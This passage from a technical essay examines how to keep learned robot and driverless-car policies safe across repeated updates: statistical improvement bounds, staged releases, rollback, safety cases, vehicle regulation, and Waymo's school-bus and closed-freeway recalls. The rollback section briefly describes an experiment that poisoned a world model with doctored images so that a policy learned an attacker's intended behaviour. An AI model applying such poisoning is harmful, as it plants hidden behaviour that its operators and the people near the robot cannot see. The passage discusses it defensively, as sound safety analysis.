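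The proof applies to a finite number of states and actions, and the guaranteed margin can be very loose. For a 5 × 5 grid with four moves, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, N must reach about 33 million before the formula's error term falls below a tenth of the largest possible return. Any improvement predicted from the data reduces the margin, but recording the same slip tens of millions of times is still impractical.

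SPIBB can still work much better in practice than its proof guarantees. Laroche and colleagues repeated each of their main experiments 100,000 times with new random data and looked at the worst 1% of the resulting policies as well as the average. A looser variant, which is also allowed to reduce the use of poorly known actions, was even safer than the original and usually performed better, although it has no proof of safe improvement.

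All these guarantees concern the average return, which may rise even as harm increases. Suppose a quadruped earns 1 point for each completed round and loses 10 for each fall. A new version completes 95% of its rounds instead of 90%, but falls in 0.5% of them instead of 0.1%. Its average return rises by 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 points, although it falls five times as often. Thomas's publication list includes a 2021 extension of SPIBB with separate safety constraints, again for finite problems. Even so, a limit on *expected* cost belongs to the lowest of Brunke and colleagues' three levels of safety. The middle level guarantees that the robot respects each limit with a stated probability, and the highest guarantees that it always does.

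### Repeating the same task

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, guarantee that the robot always respects its limits and that its cost never rises from one repetition to the next. Their controller stores every state from earlier successful runs and the cost of finishing the task from each one. It plans a few steps ahead, and each plan must end in one of the stored states. Among the plans that respect the limits, it chooses the one with the lowest total cost, including the stored cost of finishing.

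The proof relies on the previous run always being available. At the start, the controller could copy that run, so the plan it chooses can't have a higher cost. After each step, it can follow the rest of its current plan and then continue with a stored action, so it always has a valid plan. By the same argument, the predicted total cost never rises during the run.

In one simulation, a car had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a target in as little time as possible. The first run took 39 steps, and the next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16.

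The proof requires the controller's model to match the real machine exactly. Every run must start in the same state, with the same limits and cost function, and the team needs one safe run to begin with. Rosolia and Borrelli note that a racing team can get such a run by driving very slowly. In another simulation, the controller had to estimate the car's unknown acceleration limit, but it was given the formula in which the limit appeared.

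These conditions suit a robot arm that repeats one movement in a cage, but not the quadruped, because a stored path across dry concrete is no longer safe once oil has leaked onto the floor. Learning may even make an error in the model more dangerous. A slow first run leaves a wide margin, but the car's final run used almost all the acceleration the model allowed. If the floor had 10% less grip than the model assumed, the slow run would probably still succeed, but the fast one would need more grip than the floor provides.

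### When deployment changes the data

The theorems so far assume that the world doesn't react to the new version. But people react to robots, so each release can change the data the team uses for the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a team repeatedly retrains a model on the data its last version produced. Its main examples are social, such as a bank that makes risky borrowers more likely to default by charging them more interest.

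For a robot, imagine a delivery vehicle that predicts what share of pedestrians will step out in front of it. The higher the prediction, the more slowly it drives, and people learn that they can safely step out. Suppose the share who do so is

```
10%  +  s × predicted share
```

where s measures how strongly people react. Let s be 0.5, and let the first version expect nobody to step out. In fact 10% do, so the second version predicts 10%. Then 15% step out, then 17.5%, and the predictions settle at 20%. If s is 1, the share rises by ten percentage points in every round until everybody steps out.

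Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining settles at a single point if s × β/c is less than 1. In this condition, s is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and c is the loss's minimum curvature. Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the settling point by at most s × β/c, so the differences between versions shrink towards zero. For squared error, β and c are equal, so the condition is s < 1. Without these conditions, retraining can fail to settle.

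In one of their examples, the updates never settle, and a fleet of factory carts could behave the same way. The carts take corridor A unless the model predicts more than a 50% chance of congestion there. The first version of the model predicts no congestion, so all the carts take corridor A and jam it. The second version, trained on that jam, sends them all through corridor B, which leaves A empty. The third version therefore sends them back to A, repeating the first version's mistake and restarting the cycle.

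A robot can create a similar cycle without any reaction from people. If version k+1 avoids oil, its logs contain no slips, and a successor trained only on those logs may no longer avoid oil.

Keeping all the old data helps with this. In the corridor example, a model trained on every round so far predicts a probability of congestion of 0, then 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, gradually approaching 0.5. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a much more general result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. If a team trains its versions with any no-regret method and then picks one at random for each use, the mixture becomes stable, however strongly the world reacts, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data the mixture produces. The argument resembles the one for DAgger, which also guarantees a good average over the sequence. Randomising is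 necessary in general because a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute.

A stable system can still be unsafe, though. In the corridor example, the forecast of 50% is accurate because corridor A is congested half the time, but the carts still jam it every other round. The delivery vehicle's settled forecast of 20% is also accurate, yet twice as many people step in front of it as when its forecast was zero. Retraining can't reveal this problem because the predictions match the data. Perdomo and colleagues show that under suitable conditions the settling point is close to the best possible one, but only as judged by the loss that the team chose to measure.

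The random mixture is also unattractive for a robot because it includes every early version of the policy, so an operator who followed the theorem literally would sometimes run the quadruped with the policy that slips on oil.

### An error budget for twenty releases

If each of twenty updates independently has a 5% chance of being worse than its predecessor, the chance of at least one regression is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

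Real updates aren't independent, because they share training data, simulators and test scenarios. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the risk over any number of updates is at most 2δ, which would be 10% here. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ for k updates. For twenty updates at 5%, that bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Thomas adds that nobody has shown whether the smaller figure, 1 − (1 − δ)^k, holds for the method, because its successive tests share training data. If each update's risk is exactly 5%, the overall risk could be anywhere from 5%, if the errors always occur in the same series of updates, to 100%, if no series ever contains more than one error.

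The 64% figure is also pessimistic if δ is only an upper limit on the risk of each update. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, the method wrongly approved a policy in fewer than 0.6% of Mountain Car trials and never in the other two problems. If each of twenty independent updates had a 0.6% risk, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 11%. A team can't count on such low rates for its own robot, but it can choose a smaller δ.

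If the team knows that it will make twenty releases, it can allow each one a risk of 5%/20, or 0.25%. If it doesn't know how many there will be, it can give update k the risk

```
δ_k  =  6δ / (π²k²)
```

where π is the number 3.14, not a policy. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the risks add up to δ however many updates follow. This holds whether or not the errors are independent, as long as each test keeps to its own limit.

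The allowance shrinks quickly, but the number of test runs needed grows more slowly. Suppose a candidate is unacceptable if it fails in more than 1% of runs, and the team releases it only after a fixed number of new runs without a failure. With a constant 5% risk of passing an unacceptable candidate, each release takes 299 runs. With the shrinking allowance and a total risk of 5%, the numbers of runs needed are as follows.

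| Update | Permitted risk | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 348 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 486 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 668 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 806 |
| 20 | 0.008% | 944 |

The tenth update has less than a hundredth of the original risk allowance but needs only 2.7 times as many runs. If a single test of this kind is feasible, so is controlling the risk over a whole series.

Covering a whole series of updates takes more runs when the team compares two versions by a rare event. With N-SCORE, the sequential test that Matni and Pappas helped develop, the running score for the tenth update would have to reach about 3,290, compared with 20 for a single update. That takes at least 12 pairs of runs in which only the old version falls, instead of five. If the old version falls once in 10,000 runs, the team needs about 120,000 pairs in all instead of 50,000.

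The budget limits how often the team approves a version that is worse by more than the permitted margin, but losses within the margin can still add up. If each release may be two percentage points worse than the one before, twenty correct approvals could lower a success rate from 95% to 55%. The team can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with a fixed early version. It still needs the comparison with the previous release, because a candidate could match the early version and yet lose improvements made since then. The team has to divide the permitted risk between the two comparisons.

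### How much of the end-to-end guarantee exists

The Pennsylvania and Berkeley project set out to guarantee safety across the whole cycle of design, deployment and redesign. A simple sum shows what such a guarantee would have to cover. If a team compares harm rates at every release, then with probability at least 1 − (δ_1 + … + δ_K),

```
harm rate of version K   ≤   harm rate of the first version
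                             + (m_1 + … + m_K)
                             + (d_1 + … + d_K)
```

Here m_k is the margin allowed at release k, and d_k is any extra harm the comparison missed, because the world changed, people reacted to the new version, or the tests left out a hazard.

The group has made progress on some of these terms. N-SCORE controls the risk δ_k of a single comparison. The results on domain randomisation make a good candidate more likely, at least for linear systems whose true values lie within the modelled range. The group's prediction error bounds may help with parts of the cycle, such as monitoring.

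None of this work bounds d_k in general, and neither does the guarantee for fallback-safe control once the environment has changed. For known unknowns, the parts of an end-to-end guarantee exist separately, and the strongest apply to simple systems. Nobody has combined them into a proof for a learned policy across repeated releases. For unknown unknowns, the central term is still missing.

A team can still make a useful conditional claim about its own releases. For example, it could say with 95% confidence that no version's fall rate exceeded its predecessor's by more than a stated margin on the floors and tasks from which the team drew its tests. To extend that claim to a factory floor next month, the team would have to argue separately that the tests still cover that floor.

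## Releasing an update and renewing the safety case

The factory team's candidate has passed its tests, but it hasn't been used at most of the sites where the fleet operates. If an operator updated 5,000 of these quadrupeds at once and the new gait had a fault, all of them would have it. A staged release updates the fleet gradually, so a fault does less harm before somebody notices it. It also produces evidence from real sites for the safety case, the structured argument that the robot is acceptably safe for a stated use.

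### Shadow running

In shadow mode, π_k still controls the robot while the candidate receives the same sensor data and computes what it would have done. The team halts the release if the candidate crashes, takes too long to choose an action, or chooses one that would plainly have been dangerous, such as a step over the edge of a landing. Shadow mode adds almost no risk, and it can expose problems with real sensor data or timing, as well as a retrained monitor that raises too many false alarms.

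Shadow mode can't show what the candidate's actions would have led to. If the candidate chooses a short step where π_k chooses a long one, the robot takes the long one, and everything afterwards follows from that. The shuffling gait may therefore look fine in shadow mode, because the robot never uses it on a real stair. A policy that estimates grip from the last half-second of movement may also choose different actions than it would if it were in control, because the movement it receives comes from the old gait.

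### A small share of the fleet, then more

Next, the operator lets the candidate control a small group of robots, say 50. The operator should choose these robots at random within each site and compare them with robots that keep π_k at the same sites in the same weeks. Otherwise, the operator could mistake the effect of a dry month for an improvement in the policy.

The release stops after any serious event, such as a fall down stairs, or when a more common warning sign exceeds a limit the team set beforehand. Suppose robots running π_k slip about once every 100 hours. In 10,000 hours they would slip about 100 times, and 130 slips among the updated robots in the same number of hours would be just enough to distinguish an increase from chance. The team should count slips using the leg sensors rather than alarms, because a retrained monitor may raise more or fewer alarms for the same slips.

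Serious faults are usually much rarer. Suppose the new version has one that occurs on average once per 100,000 operating hours. Fifty robots running for 200 hours each give 10,000 hours, so the expected number of occurrences is 0.1. The chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%, so there is about a 90% chance that the fault will not appear at this stage and will reach the rest of the fleet.

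| Robots updated, 200 hours each | Chance of seeing this fault | Rarest fault with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | One per 3,300 hours |
| 500 | 63% | One per 33,000 hours |
| 5,000 | Over 99.9% | One per 330,000 hours |

The 50 robots would have to run continuously for 250 days to have a 95% chance of encountering the fault. The whole fleet would encounter it after about 20 hours on average. A small first stage therefore protects mainly against common faults. If a fault occurs once per 1,000 hours of robot operation and the operator needs six hours to notice and react, 5,000 robots will have about 30 failures in that time, while 50 robots will probably have none.

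As the operator widens the release, it should add new conditions as well as more robots, because fifty robots in dry, level warehouses could run for a year without encountering oil or stairs. Later stages can also reveal problems that appear only when many updated robots share a space, like the carts that all chose the same corridor. Each stage has to last long enough for bystanders' reports to arrive, since these may come days after the robots' logs.

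### Rollback

Rollback means reinstalling the old version. The operator should decide in advance what triggers it and who can order it without waiting for a diagnosis. Each robot should switch while it is parked, because changing gait halfway up a staircase is hazardous. The operator has to restore the policy, the monitor's thresholds and the calibration together, since thresholds for one gait are wrong for another.

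Going back to π_k brings back the fault that the update repaired. The operator should therefore keep the aisle beside the leaking machine closed until the release is complete, and be ready to close it again if the fleet later returns to π_k. If the old version is too dangerous to run, the operator has to stop the fleet or restrict where it works.

Reinstalling a model doesn't always undo its effects. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the safety of world models, which are learned models that predict the results of a robot's actions. It describes an experiment in which a policy trained on a world model's predictions while the world model was being fed doctored images. The world model itself was unchanged, but the policy learned the behaviour the attacker intended, so reinstalling the world model would have repaired nothing. An accidental fault can spread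 in the same way, so after a rollback the team has to find out which maps, stored estimates and other models were built from the faulty version's data.

### Which claims an update invalidates

Wang and colleagues use the term assurance renewal for deciding whether an earlier safety claim can carry over to a changed system. They hold that successful adaptation is no evidence that the system is still safe after the update. If a quadruped learns to cross oil, for example, that success doesn't support the claims in its safety case about stopping distances, stairs and missed alarms. Some of the evidence for those claims came from parts that the update replaced.

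Suppose a later version of the quadruped plans with a world model. An encoder turns sensor readings into a compact internal description of the situation. A dynamics model predicts how that description will change after each possible action, and a cost function scores the predicted futures so the planner can choose one. A safety filter then overrides any action that would leave the robot without a safe way out. The first two columns of the table follow Wang and colleagues, and the third applies them to the quadruped.

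| Change | Claim that may lapse | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| New encoder | The robot's confidence in its internal description is well calibrated | A monitor that uses this description misses more failures than its stated rate |
| New dynamics model | Prediction errors stay within the filter's margin | Predictions improve on average but get worse on ramps, so the filter permits a step that ends in a fall |
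| New cost function | Safe plans score better than dangerous ones | A higher penalty for delay makes the route along the stair edge the cheapest |
| New sensor or sensor software | The robot reacts within a stated time | Images arrive later and the robot stops too late |

A new camera can make a robot dangerous even if every learned weight stays the same. If the camera delivers each image a tenth of a second later than the old one did, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before it reacts. A robot that used to stop 10 centimetres short of an edge will now go 5 centimetres past it.

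Changing one part also affects other parts. A new encoder alters the input to the dynamics model, the cost function and perhaps the monitor, so the team has to recheck all of them. A new cost function doesn't change the encoder but may send the robot to places where nobody has checked the encoder. Claims about unchanged parts can carry over only if the robot still uses those parts under the same conditions.

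Retesting each part separately isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model's forecasts of where pedestrians will be are well calibrated over three seconds on urban routes. Even if that is true, the planner may take the robot too close to people, so the team has to test the forecast, the plan and the resulting movement together.

Changing fewer parts can reduce the work of renewing the safety case. AdaWM, a driving system in the review, detects a mismatch between its policy and its dynamics model and adapts only the component responsible. This should keep more of the old safety claims valid, though the experiments with such methods don't show that an updated system keeps every safe property of its predecessor. Developers can't limit an update to one component in an end-to-end system. Retraining may change any part of its behaviour, so it is safest to assume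 that every claim about that behaviour has lapsed.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing an update offline on fixed sets of normal and difficult cases, then trying it in shadow mode or a small deployment. If prediction errors or interventions rise, the team should freeze learning, restore an earlier version, narrow the operating conditions or call in a person. This advice is sensible, but they present no experiment showing how many bad updates these checks stop. They also found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically recertify a system that keeps changing.

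### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case can also become outdated without any update, for instance when a factory changes its floor coating. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, deals with this through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement exceeds the limit, the team has to treat the claim as doubtful, even if nobody was hurt.

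For the quadruped, the safety case might include the claim that at most one step in 1,000 on stairs clears the edge by less than two centimetres. If 50 updated robots each climb 1,000 steps a day, about 50 low steps a day would be within the limit. A shuffling gait that produced 150 would exceed it on the first day, possibly long before anyone saw a robot fall.

This is a leading indicator because it measures something that comes before harm, while a lagging indicator counts the harm itself. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the European Commission reported in October 2026 on a test of two leading indicators, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5. The time left before a collision scored 0.832. These are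 good results, but the recordings come from human drivers. A release decision also needs evidence that a software version with fewer close gaps will have fewer crashes, which this test doesn't provide.

The team has to keep the figures for each version separate. Suppose π_k had 10 falls down stairs in a million hours, and its successor has had three in 10,000 hours. The combined rate is about 1.3 falls per 100,000 hours, which is below a limit of 2, but the new version's rate is 30 per 100,000 hours. If the new version were really as safe as π_k, the chance of three or more falls in 10,000 hours would be about one in 6,500.

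ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even when no component has failed. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) attributes these hazards to an incomplete or faulty specification, or to a system that isn't capable enough for its operating conditions. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and is meant to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Since nobody can deliberately test an unknown scenario, the standard requires field monitoring after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of assurance to AI components in vehicles, including during operation.

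Neither standard was written for factory robots, but the team can borrow the method. It helps to list next to each claim the software parts and site conditions it depends on. When one of these changes, the team can look up which claims to recheck.

### Waymo's release decisions

In 2025 Waymo published twelve acceptance criteria that it uses to decide whether its driverless cars are ready. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them to software updates that affect safety, as well as to new areas and new vehicle types. The criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended places, keeps known risks low and has monitoring that can catch new ones. They combine measurements with expert judgement, because Waymo considers no single metric sufficient. A Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board take part in the decision, and Waymo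 checks its predictions against crash data collected after release.

This is more than most developers disclose, and applying the criteria to updates is the right policy. But the announcement gives no numerical thresholds, so an outsider can't use it to judge whether a particular release should have passed. The crash data come too late to stop a bad release, and injuries are rare enough that several versions may have been on the road before a trend appears.

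The main difficulty is that Waymo judges its own work. A company that has spent months on an update, and loses money while it waits, has reasons to read borderline evidence favourably. Even a scrupulous developer tends to overlook the same problems when it sets the release criteria as it did when it designed the system. Waymo has had to recall software that it had cleared for release. A developer can reduce the problem by committing to its thresholds before it sees the results, and by letting outsiders choose some of the tests. Somebody whose pay doesn't depend on the release date should also be able to block the release.

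### UN and EU rules for vehicles

The law could supply such an outsider, but countries differ on whether an authority examines an update before release. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN approved two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Each country can adopt the first, Global Technical Regulation 26, into its own law in full, in part or not at all. Authorities will approve vehicles under the second, UN Regulation 185, which isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

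In minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules depend less on pass-or-fail tests than on audited safety management, a safety case and reports from vehicles in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft technical regulation sets no numerical performance requirements. Manufacturers must investigate safety-relevant events and use what they learn to revise their list of hazards, much as the factory team does, but they must also report the events to the authorities.

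The treatment of updates is less settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group put system updates on its list of topics for future work. Since then, it has listed differing government proposals. The Netherlands suggested auditing how a company manages its AI, partly so that authorities wouldn't have to approve each model update again. The European Commission proposed explicitly linking field findings to corrective action and a review of the approval. It also wants an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Britain has pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence", which manufacturers need in order to know which events to report, is logically inconsistent.

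For now, countries that apply UN Regulation 156 require manufacturers to have an approved process for software updates. The manufacturer must decide whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the authority must consider the change before the update goes out, and may extend the approval or ask for new tests. A retrained driving policy should normally count as such a change, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's working party on automated vehicles adopted amendments to this regulation in September 2026.

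The EU has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which the European Commission last amended in March with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Under these rules too, a change to the approved system goes back to the authority. But Nolte and colleagues found that the original 2022 rules define "unreasonable" risk, as a level higher than that of a competent and careful human driver, without defining "risk" or "safety".

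That benchmark allows an update to make the software less safe. Suppose that over the same distance, careful drivers injure ten people, cars running the old software injure two, and cars running the new software injure four. The update has doubled the injuries but still satisfies the definition. An operator that wants each version to be at least as safe as the last has to set that requirement itself.

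### US recalls

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and an update needs no federal assessment before release. If a manufacturer or the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), finds a safety defect, the manufacturer must report it within five working days and repair it free of charge. A repair delivered as a wireless software update still counts as a recall.

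NHTSA can investigate a repair that doesn't work, but it doesn't have to test the new software before release. Until something goes wrong, it is therefore up to the manufacturer to check whether the repair has caused a regression. NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles, and in 2026 it asked to renew that programme with lighter reporting duties. Its planned guidance on safety cases and on changes after deployment will be voluntary.

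### The EU AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle law, but its rules for high-risk systems were also written for AI safety components in other products. In the 2024 text, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the legal requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial. Providers of such systems must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

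The factory team could plan for the robot to update its grip estimate within stated limits and have that assessed once, but it couldn't have planned the repair for oil because it hadn't thought of oil. Repairs for unknown unknowns are therefore the updates most likely to need a new assessment, which is reasonable but slows down the repairs that matter most. ERTICO also reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, has entered into force. Manufacturers should check the amended text for deadlines and for how the Act now applies to machinery.

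The EU Machinery Regulation, which covers factory robots, applies from 20 January 2027; until then the older Machinery Directive remains in force. The Regulation requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform safety functions. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the behaviour evolves, and the machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is debatable whether the term covers a network that learns only offline and stays fixed in use.

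Once a product is certified, the manufacturer must tell the outside body about changes that may affect compliance, and these changes need additional approval. Under a separate rule, anyone who makes an unplanned modification that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures, takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. For the quadruped, a retrained monitor that triggers emergency stops could well need outside approval. A retrained gait might not need approval if it performs no safety function, even though the gait is what causes the robot to trip on the stairs.

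## Two recurring faults in Waymo's driverless cars

Operators rarely publish what happens between a field failure and the release meant to fix it. Waymo has to disclose part of this because it must give NHTSA a dated account for each recall. The company has recalled its cars for driving past stopped school buses and for entering closed freeway lanes. In both cases, some of its cars repeated the fault after an update.

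### Driver, Simulator and Critic

Waymo's December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes three learned systems. The Driver plans the car's movements. The Simulator generates traffic, weather and sensor readings for training and testing the Driver. The Critic identifies poor driving, both real and simulated. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to each of these jobs, then trains smaller models to imitate the adapted versions, which are too big to run in a car or across hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

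A discovery on the road leads to a new release in four steps:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips.
2. Waymo generates better alternatives to what the car did and adds them to the Driver's training data.
3. The improved Driver runs in the Simulator, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
4. Waymo releases the new Driver if a safety review, which now uses its twelve acceptance criteria, finds no unreasonable risk.

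Waymo warns in a later post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The risk remains if the Critic is built from the same foundation model as the Driver. If that model represents a coned-off lane much like an open one, the Driver may enter it, the Critic may fail to flag the error, and the Simulator may never produce a convincing example of such a lane.

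Waymo has some protection against this. Its engineers study the hardest cases, riders and local communities send in complaints, and a separate system in the car checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. But neither post gives figures for how often these measures catch something the Critic missed or how often a repaired fault returns.

### How the school-bus fault arose

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped as required, but in autumn 2025 some set off again too early.

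In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

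Testing the new prediction method by itself might not have revealed this safety regression, because the danger came from combining the new predictions with an older feature that had seemed harmless.

Waymo's field monitoring picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then passed it. The first of 12 citations that Waymo has linked to the fault came three days later. In October its engineers investigated why cars were passing buses more often, and found the cause. On 30 October a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular release. The repair reached the fleet in stages from 5 November to 17 November, with the last stage coming eight weeks after the first known event.

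NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October after a media report about one car. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency's letter to Waymo, describes how this car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students who were getting off, and turned left around the bus. Waymo's filing doesn't establish whether this car had the same fault as the cars that stopped and then set off again.

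NHTSA asked Waymo how it had first learned of each event, when a remote assistant may let a car pass a stopped bus, and how often each car had encountered a stopped bus. Turning a count of passings into a rate requires the last figure.

On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly and decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the repair. The filing reports no collisions, but its only evidence that the repair works is a mention of "successful validation", without figures for how many buses the new software encountered in simulation or on a test track, or how often it passed one.

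In a statement quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's overall record but accepted that its cars should have behaved better around buses. Axios also reported that Waymo had been asked to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. This pause would have reduced the danger while engineers checked the repair, although school buses also stop at many places far from a school.

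### Passings after the November update

Austin school officials soon reported at least three more passings, according to The Washington Times (2025). Texas officials had counted at least 19 in all, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). The officials counted passings in Texas, while Waymo counted citations that it had linked to one fault, so the difference between the 19 passings and Waymo's 12 citations does not show that seven passings had another cause.

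The best-documented later event happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

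The November repair was meant to keep a waiting car from driving on just to get out of a bus's way. In January the car waited, and moved only after a person gave it the wrong answer. On this evidence, the January event had a different cause from the autumn fault, so it doesn't show that the repair failed. It shows that repairing one cause of a hazard can leave others in place. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistants 40 days before the January event.

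The NTSB is still investigating why the assistant answered "No", and the preliminary account doesn't explain what the assistant could see. Investigators also need to find out why the car needed help with a bus whose lights were flashing in daylight. If its software had already judged that the signals might be active, one contrary answer seems too little to justify moving. Waiting for a bus to leave usually takes a minute or two, whereas wrongly passing it could kill a child. A sensible rule would therefore require a second opinion before the car moves.

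The NTSB also lists a passing on 14 January, by a car that encountered a bus on a special-needs route, but gives no cause.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the repair was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the passings NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The hazard therefore persisted, but the update may still have helped. For example, if there were 24 passings in the eight weeks before the repair and 36 in the 30 school weeks after it, 60% of the passings would have come after the repair, yet the weekly number would have fallen from 3 to 1.2. If the fleet also grew, the number of passings per bus encountered would have fallen further.

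The real numbers could equally support the opposite conclusion. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total count is hidden. NHTSA hasn't reached a finding, and part of its task is to determine what caused the later school bus passings.

Waymo replied, Bot Mutiny also reports, that it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or witness and someone willing to pursue the case, and schools were closed for part of that period. The number of stopped buses Waymo's cars have encountered since March, and the number they passed, would be much better evidence.

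### Closed freeway lanes

The second fault led to two recalls within six months. The table uses Waymo's account of the first recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Details of the second recall come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
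|---|---|
| 11 April | One car drives past ramp-closure signs into a planned work zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Five more cars do the same |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo's safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
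| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software again |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed by cones |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a finished remedy |

According to the first filing, Waymo's safety committee first met about the spring events on 20 April, nine days after the first car entered a work zone and one day after five more did. The filing doesn't identify who noticed the events. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. Those measures targeted planned closures like the ones in Phoenix, and a month later seven cars drove between cones in the Bay Area.

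Waymo attributed the Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise ramp-closure signs. It concluded that the software in the Bay Area cases had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so this fault, unlike the school-bus one, doesn't appear to have started with a single recent release. Reverting to the previous version probably wouldn't have helped.

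The June repair included new software meant to recognise work zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. It also improved Waymo's handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. Slowing down was a sensible addition because it reduces the danger even when recognition fails.

The filing gives no test results for any of this. Cars began returning to freeways nine days after the first ones received the new software, too soon for road driving to provide much evidence about such rare events, so Waymo probably relied mostly on simulation and staged tests. If its simulated closures resembled those in Phoenix and the Bay Area, good results would show that the software could handle those closures but reveal little about how it would handle closures with different layouts. A stricter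 test would use layouts of cones, signs and work vehicles that the repair team had never seen.

The 13 spring entries are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they happened on only three days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake, like the ten robots that slip on one oil leak. The team therefore had closer to three discoveries than 13 to use in diagnosing the fault. The number of cars matters more for protecting people, since each one could have hit a worker. An operator can limit such clusters by keeping the rest of its fleet off a stretch of road as soon as one car enters a closure there.

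### Whether the June repair failed

There were 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 events in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts can't show whether the repair helped without the number of closed lanes the cars encountered in each period. If the cars encountered twice as many in autumn, for example, the rate per closed lane fell by more than half.

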